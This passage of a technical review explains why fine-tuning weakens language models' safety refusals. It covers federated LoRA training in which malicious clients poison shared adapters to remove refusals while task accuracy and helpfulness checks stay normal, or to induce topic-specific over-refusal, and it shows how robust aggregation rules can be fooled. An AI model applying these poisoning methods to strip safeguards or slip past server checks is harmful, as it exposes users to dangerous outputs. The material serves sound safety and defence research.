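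The filter removes most of the gradient, but the remaining step is much more closely aligned with the gradient than a random step would be. If the rows of a random A have length one and are at right angles to one another, a rank-8 filter on 4,096 inputs keeps on average 8/4,096, or 0.2%, of the gradient's squared length. The cosine between the filtered step and the full gradient is then about 0.044. A random change to the same 16.8 million weights would typically have a cosine of 0.00024, about 180 times smaller. Averaged over random choices of A, the filter shrinks every component of the gradient by the same factor, so it shrinks components along safety-sensitive directions no more than the rest.

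*LoRA-GA²* (2026) shows that this formula remains the leading term over several small steps, even though A also begins to train. The error grows with the cube of the step size times the number of steps. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) splits the same update into the full gradient G and a "noise" term, G(AᵀA − I). This term is random because A is random, but it still depends on G. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) likewise treats A more as a random perturbation than as a store of learned knowledge. On this account, A determines which part of the gradient from the task data enters the update.

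With Adam, which many fine-tuning runs use, the first step instead moves each entry of B by about the learning rate η, in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient, so the effective weights change by −η sign(GAᵀ)A. (IA)³ filters the gradient differently, by rescaling rows. If Gᵢ and Wᵢ are row i of the gradient and of the frozen matrix, the update changes row i by −η(Gᵢ·Wᵢ)Wᵢ, which keeps only the part of the gradient along the existing row. In both cases, the task gradient still determines the direction of the update.

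### What the training data reward

Harmful training examples produce the largest gradients where the model was most certain to refuse. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training raises the probability of each token in the example answer. Suppose a chat model starts its reply to a dangerous request with "I", as in "I cannot", 95% of the time and with "Here" 1% of the time. If the training answer begins with "Here", the gradient raises the score for "Here" with a strength of 0.99 and lowers the score for "I" with a strength of 0.95. Once the probability of "Here" reaches 90%, the strength of the upward push falls to 0.1.

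Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tracked this process step by step while fine-tuning all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 experiments. The ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Zhang and colleagues measured the gradients in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that those from harmful examples pointed strongly against those from safety examples, which is enough to explain why harmful fine-tuning weakens safety.

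Ye and colleagues argue that harmless examples reward much the same behaviour as harmful ones, because following any instruction means answering directly and in detail without refusing. They proposed this to explain why a server could not tell harmful clients from ordinary ones, and did not measure the overlap. The closest measurement comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that safety gradients conflict with those for mathematics or programming. The conflict was weak at any one step, with the cosine between the gradients staying around zero and frequently falling below it, but the damage built up. The Llama model's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after five passes through a set of school mathematics problems and to 14.5% after 20. Training on database queries raised it to 28.5% and then 45.0%.

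*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leaving out conflicting examples prevents the damage, and found that it helped but most of the damage remained. The tests used full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model, with Alpaca examples ranked by how closely their gradients matched the gradient from harmful data. Training on 100 random examples raised the ASR from 6.2% to 76.2%, while training on the 100 lowest-ranked examples raised it to 52.7%. A second ranking method gave 66.7%.

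The training in that experiment was unusually destructive. In a comparable run on 100 Alpaca examples, the model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Training that destructive might break refusals with any examples. The lowest-ranked examples were also only the least conflicting ones available, so some could still have conflicted with safety. The experiment shows that filtering out conflicting examples is not enough under these settings, but not how much conflict matters in less destructive training.

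### The first few tokens

Another explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's output, which Qi, Panda and colleagues call shallow alignment. They compared the probabilities that the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma gave to each token of harmful answers. Each model's two versions differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

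These openings matter because a model that has written one usually goes on to refuse. The pretrained Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Starting the chat model's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer had the opposite effect, raising its attack success rate to 42.1%.

Shallow alignment may explain how harmless data could weaken refusals. Chat models learn to open ordinary replies with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", and they assign these phrases very high probability. Responses in a dataset of summaries or database queries usually begin with the answer itself, so the first few tokens produce a large loss and a large gradient. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that the resulting update also alters the openings the model uses to refuse.

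The timing fits this account. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised the ASR from 1.5% to 22.1% within ten steps, and it was still only 25.5% after more than 600 steps. The team then repeated its experiments with a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. These runs trained all of Llama 2's weights.

| Training data | ASR before | ASR after standard training | ASR after training with warm-up |
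|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 89.4% |
| 100 persona examples | 0% | 79.5% | 44.8% |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.8% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Warm-up prevented most of the safety loss from fine-tuning on summaries and database queries, without hurting performance on those tasks. It did not reduce the loss from fine-tuning on harmful examples. Evidently, the model had to lose its refusals to learn the harmful task but not the harmless ones.

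The team attributes the early damage to large gradients at the first tokens, which produce oversized steps. This may be only partly right, because they used a variant of Adam, which largely cancels the overall size of the gradient. Large gradients at the first tokens would then mainly determine the direction of the early steps, while the learning rate would determine their length. A run that heavily penalised changes to the first five tokens and only lightly penalised changes to later ones gives better evidence that the first tokens matter. After training on the harmful examples, the ASR was 4.6%, compared with 86.2% when the penalty was light for all tokens.

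Shallow alignment describes what a model writes, but the model may still detect danger much further into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the markers that normally introduce an assistant's turn and inserted them later in harmful answers. The model's internal signals at those markers separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer went on. Shallowness also depends on how developers train a model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond, and the effect of training was spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision.

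Guo, Chen and colleagues reach a similar view of what fine-tuning damages. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, their Llama model's internal preference for refusing still grew through the later layers, but its preference for complying grew earlier and ended higher. They also report that copying the original model's final-layer signal into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This doesn't show where the damage occurred, because the model computes its next token almost directly from that signal, so copying it would restore the original output in any case.

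### How a curved path reaches a sensitive direction

Springer and colleagues propose a third explanation, which applies even when the task gradient at first has no component in the high-impact subspace. They model training as a smooth path on which the parameters θ always move against the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss. The time t along this path corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For small t,

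θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + (t²/2)Hg

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The first term gives the initial direction of the path, and the second describes how the path curves.

A toy model has two parameters, x and y, which both start at zero. Only y affects safety, and its Fisher eigenvalue is 100. The fine-tuning loss is −x − xy. At the start, changing y does not affect this loss, so training only raises x. Once x is above zero, raising y also lowers the loss, so training raises y too. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2. The safety loss, ½ × 100 × y², is then about 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

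The Alignment Instability Condition generalises this example. Let F be the Fisher matrix for safe answers at the start of training, and let P be the projection onto its leading eigenvectors. The condition has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to at most a small number ε.
2. Initial orthogonality: the task gradient has almost no component in the high-impact subspace, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
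3. Curvature coupling: the bend in the path points into the subspace strongly enough that ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, where F^½ weights each direction by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Springer and colleagues prove that, if all three hold, the weighted distance moved into the subspace is at least (γ/2)t², minus a term proportional to εt and an error of order t³. The safety loss is about half the square of this distance, so its leading term is γ²t⁴/8. They call this a quartic law. In the two-parameter example, γ is 10, so this term is 12.5t⁴, which matches the values above.

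When the task gradient has a substantial component in the subspace, as with harmful examples, the distance grows in proportion to t and the safety loss in proportion to t². Under the quartic law, the loss grows more slowly at first and then faster, which Springer and colleagues offer as the reason safety can seem to fail suddenly.

### Gaps in the quartic law

The paper's derivation has a gap because it uses F to estimate safety loss with an error of order t³. For very small t, t³ is much larger than t⁴, so subtracting the error from the t⁴ term can make the lower bound negative. The bound could become positive at larger t, but the approximation may no longer hold there.

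The t³ term must vanish in one special case, where the starting model is ideal and the initial direction has exactly zero Fisher curvature. An ideal starting model means the safety loss can never be negative, but a t³ term would make it negative for steps one way or the other. Even then, further terms of order t⁴ could add to the predicted loss or cancel it.

Assuming an ideal starting model also rules out any fine-tuning that makes the model safer, but Taraghi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless conversations often made Mistral safer. If the starting model is not ideal, its safety can rise or fall in direct proportion to t, and in short training runs this change outweighs any effect of order t⁴. The paper's extension to a weaker assumption still has the t³ error, and the argument that deals with that error in the ideal case no longer applies.

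The Fisher matrix also changes during training. Springer and colleagues allow for this if the coupling outweighs the rotation of the sensitive subspace. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that after training on 100 harmless examples, the largest safety eigenvalue in one matrix of the final layer rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for a science question task. However, they computed these eigenvalues from fixed refusals, whose gradients grow as the model becomes less likely to produce them. Part of the increase may therefore result from the loss of refusals, and it does not show that the sensitive directions became sharper before that loss.

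Nobody has yet measured γ for a language model. Springer and colleagues consider the second derivatives to require too much computation, and their experiments test other parts of the theory. They measured harm only after training finished, so they have no evidence for the fourth power specifically.

The warm-up experiment is hard to reconcile with a loss of safety that depends mainly on t. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps removes about five steps' worth of training from a run of more than 600, which lowers t by less than 1%. Yet it reduced the ASR after training on summaries from 23.4% to 3.8%. The theory describes infinitely small steps, so it leaves out the damage from large early steps, which seem to have caused most of the loss in this case. Curvature may still explain some of the remaining loss.

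Springer and colleagues also conclude that a filter fixed before training will eventually fail, because the path bends back into the subspace. This does not rule out a filter that follows the path. Zhang and colleagues recompute the safety direction at every step and prove an upper limit on the total safety loss. For a given improvement on the task, this limit shrinks as the learning rate decreases.

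### Adapters and harmless data that did little damage

The theorem applies to any smoothly trained parameters, including B and A, provided the three conditions hold for them. In LoRA, AᵀA filters the gradient when the weights first move, then filters the resulting change in the gradient. The coupling could therefore be weaker than in full fine-tuning, or stronger if the filter favours a sensitive direction. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA strengthens it.

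Their results do not consistently support this. The table gives average harm scores on AdvBench, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, after training on three harmless datasets.

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
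| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

Springer and colleagues state that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the Llama scores after LoRA training are slightly below the original model's. The same settings did severe damage with the risky financial advice, so these low scores were not due to the adapter failing to train. By contrast, training the Qwen model on the mathematics problems did substantial damage with either method.

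The Alignment Instability Condition is consistent with both models, because γ could be large in one and close to zero in the other. But it cannot predict which model will lose its refusals unless γ is measured. The theorem assumes that the coupling is strong enough and does not show that harmless fine-tuning generally produces such coupling, so the paper's description of safety loss as inevitable goes further than its evidence.

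Guo, Chen and colleagues studied how the effect of LoRA changes with the amount of training. They trained rank-32 adapters on Alpaca and compared them with full fine-tuning.

| Model | ASR before | All weights, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |

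With 100 examples (about 20 steps), LoRA slightly lowered the ASR of both models. With 5,000 examples (roughly 780 steps), the Llama model lost much of its safety behaviour while the Qwen model changed little. Llama's delayed loss could come from a curved path or from a weak conflict between task and safety gradients that repeats over hundreds of steps. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to measure safety at short intervals during one run, along with the part of each update that lies in the sensitive subspace. That part would be present from the first step if the cause were a repeated conflict, but would start near zero and grow during training if the cause were a curved path.

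## How client updates change the shared model

A party that fine-tunes a model alone can inspect its training data, and any loss of safety at first affects only its own copy. In a federation, the server combines updates trained on data it never sees. Each time a client takes part, it trains the latest shared adapter further and then gets back the combined result. Another client's data can therefore cause a hospital's model to stop refusing harmful requests, even if the hospital checked its own records carefully.

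A client with harmful data that takes part in repeated rounds can also undo any recovery of the model's refusals. If the other clients restore some refusals in one round, the harmful examples produce larger gradients against them in the next, because these gradients are largest where the model is most likely to refuse.

### Dilution and accumulation

Suppose 15 clients have equal amounts of data and all take part in every round, so FedAvg gives each a weight of 1/15. If one client's update moves the adapter by one unit in some direction, and the other 14 updates have no component in that direction, the shared adapter moves by 1/15, or about 0.067 units. If this happens in each of 20 rounds, the shared adapter moves by 20/15, or about 1.33 units in total, which is more than the one unit that a single update would produce without averaging.

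In the Fisher approximation, the safety loss from a short move grows with the square of its length. After one round, the estimated loss is 1/225 of what the client's undiluted update would cause, but after 20 rounds it is 1.78 times that amount. A safety test after the first round could easily miss a problem that is serious by the twentieth.

This calculation assumes that the client pushes equally hard in the same direction every round and that nothing opposes it. In practice, the push usually weakens as the model learns what the client's data reward. A slightly more realistic model has a single adapter parameter that starts at 0, where the model refuses, and reaches 1 when the refusals are gone. In each round, the harmful client's training moves its own copy halfway from the current value to 1. The outcome depends on what the other 14 clients do:

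| Training at the other 14 clients | Shared value after 20 rounds | Value in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the parameter alone | 0.49 | 1 |
| Moves it 5% of the way back to 0 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Moves it halfway back to 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A majority of clients can limit the effect of a small minority by actively training the model to refuse. If the majority trains on something else, it only delays the loss of refusals. Clients with medical questions or mathematics problems have few dangerous requests in their data, so their training does little to reinforce refusal, and the first two rows probably describe them better than the third.

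If each client takes one step of plain gradient descent, the weighted average that FedAvg computes from their updates is exactly the step a single party would take on all the data together. One client in 15 with only harmful examples then corresponds to a pooled dataset in which 6.7% of the examples are harmful. In the single-party experiment with 5% contamination, the model lost nearly all its refusals. Clients normally take many steps between averages, so the match is approximate, but there is no obvious reason why averaging should protect a model much better than diluting harmful examples in a large dataset does.

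A minority also gains influence when its members agree. Suppose 3 of the 15 clients train on similar harmful examples and each moves the adapter one unit in the same direction. The other 12 also move it one unit each, but in directions at right angles to one another and to the harmful one. In the average update, the harmful clients' contribution has a length of 3/15 = 0.20, and the honest clients' combined contribution has a length of √12/15 ≈ 0.23, spread over 12 directions. The two contributions are almost equally long, although the honest clients outnumber the others four to one. Real honest updates overlap with one another, so this example exaggerates the cancellation.

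When the server selects only some clients, a malicious minority's influence also varies from round to round. Ye and colleagues selected 3 of 10 clients at random in each round, and 3 of the 10 were malicious. With that arrangement, about 29% of rounds have no malicious client, but in about 18% malicious clients send most of the updates.

### Averaging the two LoRA matrices

Averaging the adapter parameters also averages the effective weights in (IA)³ and normalisation tuning, because each trained multiplier rescales part of a fixed matrix. LoRA instead multiplies two trained matrices together, so averaging each matrix separately generally does not average the effective weights.

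Averaging B and A separately can give a different update from averaging the clients' products BA. Suppose there are two clients, and B and A are each a single number. The first client has B = 2 and A = 1, so its product is 2. The second has B = 0 and A = 3, so its product is 0. The average product is 1. If the server averages B and A separately, it gets B = 1 and A = 2, so the shared adapter has a product of 2, the same as if the second client had not taken part.

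For equally weighted clients, the gap between the two results is

average of BₖAₖ − B̄Ā = average of (Bₖ − B̄)(Aₖ − Ā)

where B̄ and Ā are the averages of the clients' matrices. In the example, the right-hand side is −1, which is the difference between 1 and 2. The gap disappears if all clients have the same A or the same B, and it stays small if either matrix varies little between clients.

Some evidence suggests that A varies little early in training. Du and colleagues trained adapters for RoBERTa, a small language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the clients started from the same random A, the input directions in their final A matrices were still close to the starting ones, although the changes the clients had learned agreed only weakly. When the clients started from different random values, the similarity between their final matrices fell to about chance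 level. This suggests that a common starting point keeps the mismatch small at first, but the experiment used a small model and a short classification task, not a long chat-model run.

The mismatch can change the effect of a malicious client's update. The client's B matrix has a weight of 1/15 in the average, but in the shared adapter it acts on the inputs that the average A selects, which may differ from those the client's own A selected. If all the A matrices are similar, the effect is close to the one the client trained for. Otherwise, the update may miss some of the harmful requests it would have affected, or affect other prompts instead, so the mismatch has no fixed effect on safety.

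Several methods reduce or remove the error caused by averaging the clients' A and B matrices separately. In the comparison by Du and colleagues, FFA-LoRA gives every client the same frozen A and averages only B, which makes the result exact but limits what each adapter can learn. FLoRA combines the full products by stacking the clients' matrices side by side. FedRot-LoRA rotates each client's matrices into a common orientation before averaging them, without changing any client's product. In 2025, Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma proposed FedEx-LoRA, which also aims for exact aggregation.

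When all clients train both matrices, the server can combine their updates exactly by stacking the adapters, but the shared adapter is then larger than any client's. Stacking 15 adapters of rank 8, for example, gives a combined update with a rank of up to 120. The server could instead keep the small average adapter and have every client add the rest of the exact update to its copy of the frozen matrix. The backbone would then no longer be frozen, so unloading the adapter would not restore the original refusals.

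Exact aggregation is meant to help the shared model learn more accurately from every client, but it also carries over harmful updates accurately. It gives a malicious client's product a weight of exactly 1/15, and the effect can accumulate over many rounds, as in the first calculation.

### Chat models with malicious clients

In late 2024, Li and colleagues reported the most direct test of whether a federation can remove a backbone's existing refusals. They started from four chat models that their developers had already trained for safety: the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They froze each backbone and stored it at 4 bits per weight. Fifteen clients trained LoRA, (IA)³ or normalisation weights on medical exam questions or mathematics problems.

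Each run had zero, one or five malicious clients. A malicious client could choose its training data, but it had to follow the normal training procedure and could not edit the backbone. The attacker aimed to remove refusals while keeping the model good at the honest clients' task, so that ordinary checks would not reveal the damage.

With malicious clients, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from below 4% to more than 70% by round 20 in most LoRA runs, and typically to between 40% and 60% with the other two adapters. Li and colleagues give these ranges for runs with one and with five malicious clients combined, so the ranges do not show how much damage a single client did. They plot runs with only honest clients but give no values for them in the text. Their table of adapter sizes repeats the Qwen entries for the smaller Llama 3.2 model, which looks like a copying error. The parameter counts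 for that model are therefore unreliable, but the ASR measurements do not depend on them.

More detailed figures are available for Phi-3.5-mini with LoRA. In those runs, 3 of the 15 clients were malicious, and the server combined the updates by simple averaging for 20 rounds.

| Data at the 12 honest clients | Medical accuracy | Maths accuracy | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
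| Before training | 56.9% | 80.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Medical questions | 64.5% | 71.1% | 83.5% | 86.0% |
| Mathematics problems | 26.2% | 83.5% | 49.5% | 36.1% |
| Six clients with each | 59.5% | 82.8% | 77.5% | 77.4% |

In every run, accuracy on the honest clients' task improved, but the model stopped refusing many or most of the requests it had refused before. A hospital that tested the shared adapter only on medical questions would have seen the improvement and missed the loss of refusals.

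The loss was smaller when the honest clients trained on mathematics. Their updates may have partly opposed the malicious ones. Another possible reason is that some of the model's answers to harmful requests were too poor for the judge to count as harmful. Its medical accuracy fell from 56.9% to 26.2% in that run, so it had lost other abilities too.

The same experiments give an indirect estimate of how much the honest clients affected safety. In three further runs, two with medical data and one with mathematics, a server filter largely prevented the attack, and the ASR stayed between 0% and 3.5%. The honest updates that reached the model in those runs therefore did little damage, so the high rates in the table must come almost entirely from the malicious clients. This control is imperfect because a filter can also weaken or exclude honest updates.

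Li and colleagues also tested whether the damage fades after the malicious clients leave. Nine honest clients trained on medical questions throughout, and three malicious clients joined them for roughly the first five rounds. The attack success rate rose to up to 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench while the malicious clients were present, and did not change significantly after they left. This matches the simple model's prediction for an indifferent majority, since ordinary medical training neither removed the refusals nor restored them. An operator who expels a malicious client therefore still has to repair the shared adapter or return to an earlier version.

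### When the clients teach the refusals

Ye and colleagues instead used the pretrained Llama 2 model, without Meta's chat training, as the backbone. The honest clients trained on LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, two public collections of conversations between users and chat models, and most of the shared model's refusals came from this training. The malicious clients trained on unsafe answers from BeaverTails or on harmful material generated by another language model. The experiment therefore measures how much malicious clients interfere with refusals that the adapter is still learning from honest ones.

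According to *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), federated learning researchers typically assume that the clients do the safety training, because fine-tuning would weaken the backbone's refusals anyway. In the paper's experiment, each client had 500 ordinary instructions and used 3% of them for safety training. A malicious client in such a system reduces safety by adding harmful updates and, if it replaces an honest client, by removing some of the safety examples.

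In Ye and colleagues' tests, the judge model rated far fewer answers as safe when three of the ten clients were malicious. The table shows the share of answers to AdvBench requests that the judge rated as safe, so higher is better. It also shows a helpfulness score from MT-Bench, a set of general questions for which another language model scores the answers out of 10.

| Honest data | Malicious data | Safe answers, honest clients only | Safe answers, 3 of 10 malicious | Helpfulness, honest only → attacked |
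|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 66.2% | 26.0% | 4.19 → 4.14 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 66.2% | 11.4% | 4.19 → 4.19 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 43.3% | 12.3% | 4.75 → 4.54 |
| WildChat | Generated | 43.3% | 5.8% | 4.75 → 4.40 |

The generated data damaged safety more than the human-labelled dataset in both cases, so a shortage of public harmful data would not limit such an attack. Helpfulness changed little, although it fell somewhat in the WildChat runs.

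Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 and 100 clients, keeping 30% of them malicious. The share of safe answers fell from 56.0% to 11.4% with 50 clients and from 54.6% to 9.4% with 100. A larger federation is therefore no safer if the malicious share stays the same. A single malicious client would have less weight among 100 clients than among 10, but these runs did not test this case.

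The attack also worked on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, whose string-matching safety rate fell 44 percentage points, from 89.8% to 45.8%. Llama 2's rate fell 33 points in the corresponding run.

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same arrangement with newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It used LoRA adapters of rank 8, compared with rank 32 in Ye and colleagues' work, and varied the share of malicious clients from 20% to 50%. With BeaverTails as the malicious data and LMSYS-Chat as the honest data, two malicious clients out of ten reduced the share of Llama answers judged safe from 75.8% to 20.8%.

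The 75.8% score was measured after training with honest clients only, and Tao and colleagues report no score from before federated training. They also name both models without the "Instruct" label that marks the chat versions. The Llama model's helpfulness after honest training was only 2.7 out of 10, which would be low for a chat model even with a strict judge, so the backbone may well have been the pretrained version. If so, this experiment also measures competition between malicious clients and honest clients that were teaching the model to refuse. Of the three attack studies, only the one by Li and colleagues clearly tests whether a model loses safety that its frozen backbone already had.

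Both groups used the combination of WildChat and BeaverTails and scored the results by string matching, so three models can be compared. The figures are safety rates, so higher is better.

| Malicious clients | Llama 2 7B (Ye and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B (Tao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B (Tao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 84.8% | 97.3% |
| 10% | 54.8% | – | – |
| 20% | 36.2% | 52.5% | 67.1% |
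| 30% | 38.7% | 49.4% | 61.4% |
| 40% | 34.0% | 42.9% | 49.4% |
| 50% | – | 37.9% | 39.6% |

The first malicious clients caused most of the drop in score. For Llama 2, one malicious client in ten caused more than half of the drop that four in ten caused. For Llama 3.1, two in ten caused about 70% of the drop that five in ten caused. If each client's effect were proportional to its weight in the average, each added malicious client would lower the score by the same amount. The observed pattern fits a case where the majority's updates only weakly counteract the malicious ones, as in the middle row of the simple model, where one client in 15 eventually moves the parameter 42% of the way.

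Qwen lost safety more gradually than the Llama models. This may be because it started with a higher score, so its refusals could weaken more before its answers changed, but the experiments do not rule out other differences between the models as the cause.

Small differences in these tables are not meaningful. Llama 2 scored slightly higher with 30% malicious clients than with 20%, probably by chance. The paper by Tao and colleagues reports the honest-only runs twice, once beside each malicious dataset, and these pairs appear to repeat the same experiment. Comparing them gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. For Llama 3.1, the pairs differ by up to 2.5 percentage points in the string-matching score and up to 0.18 in helpfulness.

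The effect on helpfulness was mixed. In the LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails runs, Llama's helpfulness score rose from 2.72 to 3.18 as its safety fell sharply. With 20% malicious clients, Llama's scores fell by 0.02, 0.23 and 0.39 in the other three dataset combinations. Qwen's changes ranged from −0.32 to +0.11. Tracking only helpfulness on the server would therefore not have reliably shown that the model had stopped refusing.

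Malicious clients can also teach a model to refuse too much. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, they trained on refusals about a chosen topic, and the shared model learned to refuse questions about that topic. Its general safety scores remained high, though they tended to fall once 20% of the clients were malicious. A list of harmful requests would be a poor test for this change, because the model still refuses those requests, as it should.

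### Why LoRA was the least safe adapter

LoRA allowed the most damage in the experiments by Li and colleagues. In Taraghi and colleagues' single-party tests on harmless conversations, however, it preserved or improved safety more than the other methods did. These results are compatible if LoRA is better than the other methods at learning the behaviour in its training data.

Results on the honest tasks support this explanation, because LoRA was also the most reliable of Li and colleagues' three adapters at improving medical accuracy. An adapter that learns little about medicine in 20 rounds will probably also learn little from harmful examples. An adapter that learns well from harmless conversations can make a weakly trained model safer, because those conversations contain polite, careful answers and sometimes refusals. The same adapter also learns compliance well from harmful examples.

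Qi and colleagues similarly found that LoRA did much more damage than prefix tuning when a single party trained on harmful data, so federation is unlikely to be the cause of LoRA's poor result. Of Li and colleagues' three methods, only LoRA has the mismatch that comes from averaging B and A separately, but nothing suggests that this mismatch consistently favours harmful updates.

LoRA can also change a layer in more ways than (IA)³ can. It can connect an input direction to an output direction that the frozen matrix hardly uses, whereas (IA)³ can only strengthen or weaken signals the backbone already produces. The learning rate could matter too, since a rate that suits one adapter may barely train another.

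Li and colleagues compared the adapters after the same number of rounds, so their results don't show that (IA)³ or normalisation tuning would be safer at equal usefulness. A fairer comparison would train each adapter to the same accuracy on the honest task and then measure safety. Choosing a smaller adapter reduced the damage in these experiments but did not come close to preserving the original refusals. Even after 20 rounds, models trained with (IA)³ or normalisation tuning typically gave harmful answers to around half of the requests.

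### Honest clients with different data

The shared model can become less safe without an attacker if honest clients' data contain harmful examples. *FedDetox* (2026) calls this "unintended data poisoning" and gives the example of everyday emails whose emotional content acts as toxic training data. It argues that models that fit on phones are especially exposed, because the classifiers that could screen the data are too large to run there. The single-party results on contaminated data make this a serious concern, since clients may not know that their data are harmful and the server cannot inspect the data.

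Training on purely harmless data may also weaken a model's safety. In the LoRA experiments by Guo, Chen and colleagues, the Llama model lost much of its safety after roughly 780 steps on ordinary examples. Federated training can run longer than that; in Li and colleagues' runs, each client took 50 steps per round, or 1,000 steps over 20 rounds.

Averaging might reduce or worsen this slow loss of safety. Suppose 15 honest clients each send an update with a part common to all of them and a part specific to their own task. If the specific parts are unrelated and similar in length, their average is about √15, or 3.9, times shorter than any one of them, while the common part keeps its full length. Accidental damage that differs from client to client would therefore mostly cancel. But Zhang and colleagues found that both mathematics and programming gradients conflicted weakly with safety. If updates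 from medical, legal and programming clients all slightly weaken refusals by changing the model in the same direction, averaging would preserve that change and it would accumulate over the rounds.

The federated experiments offer only partial evidence on which effect is stronger. The filtered runs with Phi-3.5-mini suggest that 20 rounds of medical or mathematical training did little harm to the model's refusals, but in each run all the honest clients had the same kind of data. When Li and colleagues mixed medical and mathematical clients, they also included three malicious clients, and every filter they tried failed, so we cannot tell from those results what the honest clients would have done alone. Ye and colleagues' most varied run, with five datasets spread over ten clients, also included four malicious clients.

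Ye and colleagues show that honest clients' data strongly affect safety when the backbone rarely refuses requests on its own. In runs with only honest clients, the judge rated 66.2% of answers as safe after training on LMSYS-Chat, 43.3% after training on WildChat, and 42.1% when every client replaced half of its LMSYS-Chat examples with programming instructions. The clients in the two less safe runs had fewer or weaker examples of refusal in their data, so two federations of well-meaning clients could produce models that differ in safety by more than 20 percentage points.

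## Whether a server can recognise unsafe updates

If harmful training changes an adapter update in a recognisable way, the server can drop that update before averaging the rest, even without seeing the training data. Researchers have tried two ways to recognise such updates. Robust aggregation rules compare the updates in a round with one another and limit the influence of any that stand out. Detectors trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless updates classify each update individually.

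### What robust aggregation assumes about honest clients

Robust aggregation rules use only the numbers in the updates, not the model's answers. Each rule therefore depends on an assumption about how updates from honest clients are distributed.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each adapter parameter instead of their average. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. The geometric median treats each update as a single point and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. All three rely on honest clients sending roughly similar updates, so that the middle lies among those updates.

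The median can do worse than plain averaging when honest clients disagree. Suppose six medical clients move a parameter by +1 and six mathematics clients move it by −1. The median and the average of these 12 values are both 0. If three malicious clients also move the parameter by +1, there are nine values of +1 and six of −1, so the median rises to +1, while the average rises only to 3/15 = 0.2.

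Krum measures the distances between updates and keeps the one closest to its nearest neighbours, while Multi-Krum keeps several. Both assume that honest updates form the tightest group. FoolsGold assumes nearly the opposite, that clients controlled by one attacker tend to send updates that point in the same direction, so it reduces the weight of clients whose updates are very similar.

Clustering rules sort the updates into groups by direction and keep the largest group. ClippedClustering first shortens unusually long updates, and FLAME combines clustering and clipping with added noise. These rules work only if the honest clients form the largest group.

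DnC ("divide and conquer") is a spectral rule that uses a singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the updates vary most, then removes the clients furthest out along it. This works if the malicious clients cause the largest variation. Ye and colleagues point out that Krum and DnC also need the operator to say in advance how many malicious clients to expect, which a real operator is unlikely to know.

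Differences between honest clients can make DnC remove the wrong ones. Suppose 3 of 15 clients are malicious and their updates are a distance D from the honest average. This creates a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × D² = 0.16D² in that direction. Suppose also that the 12 honest clients form two equal groups a distance E apart, at right angles to the malicious direction. Their variance is 0.8 × (E/2)² = 0.2E², which is larger once E exceeds about 0.9D. DnC then compares updates along the line between the two honest groups. The malicious updates fall at the midpoint of that line, so DnC keeps them and removes honest clients.

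### Rounds with a malicious majority

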